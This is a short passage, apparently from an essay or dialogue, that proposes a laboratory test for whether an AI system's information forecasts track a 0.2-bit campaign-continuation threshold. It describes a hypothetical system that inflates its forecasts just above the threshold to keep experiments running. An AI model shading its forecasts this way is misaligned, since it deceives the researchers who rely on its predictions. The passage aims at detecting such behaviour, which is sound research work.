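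The defender's reply suggests a test that a laboratory could run. Suppose the laboratory's code continues a campaign only when the system forecasts at least 0.2 bits of information from the next experiment. If the system is only predicting, its forecasts should not depend on that threshold. A system selected for keeping campaigns going would tend to produce forecasts just above it. The laboratory could raise the threshold to 0.3 bits, give the system the new value, and see whether the forecasts rise too. If the system can't use the new value while it is running, the laboratory would have to repeat the training with the new threshold and compare the two versions.
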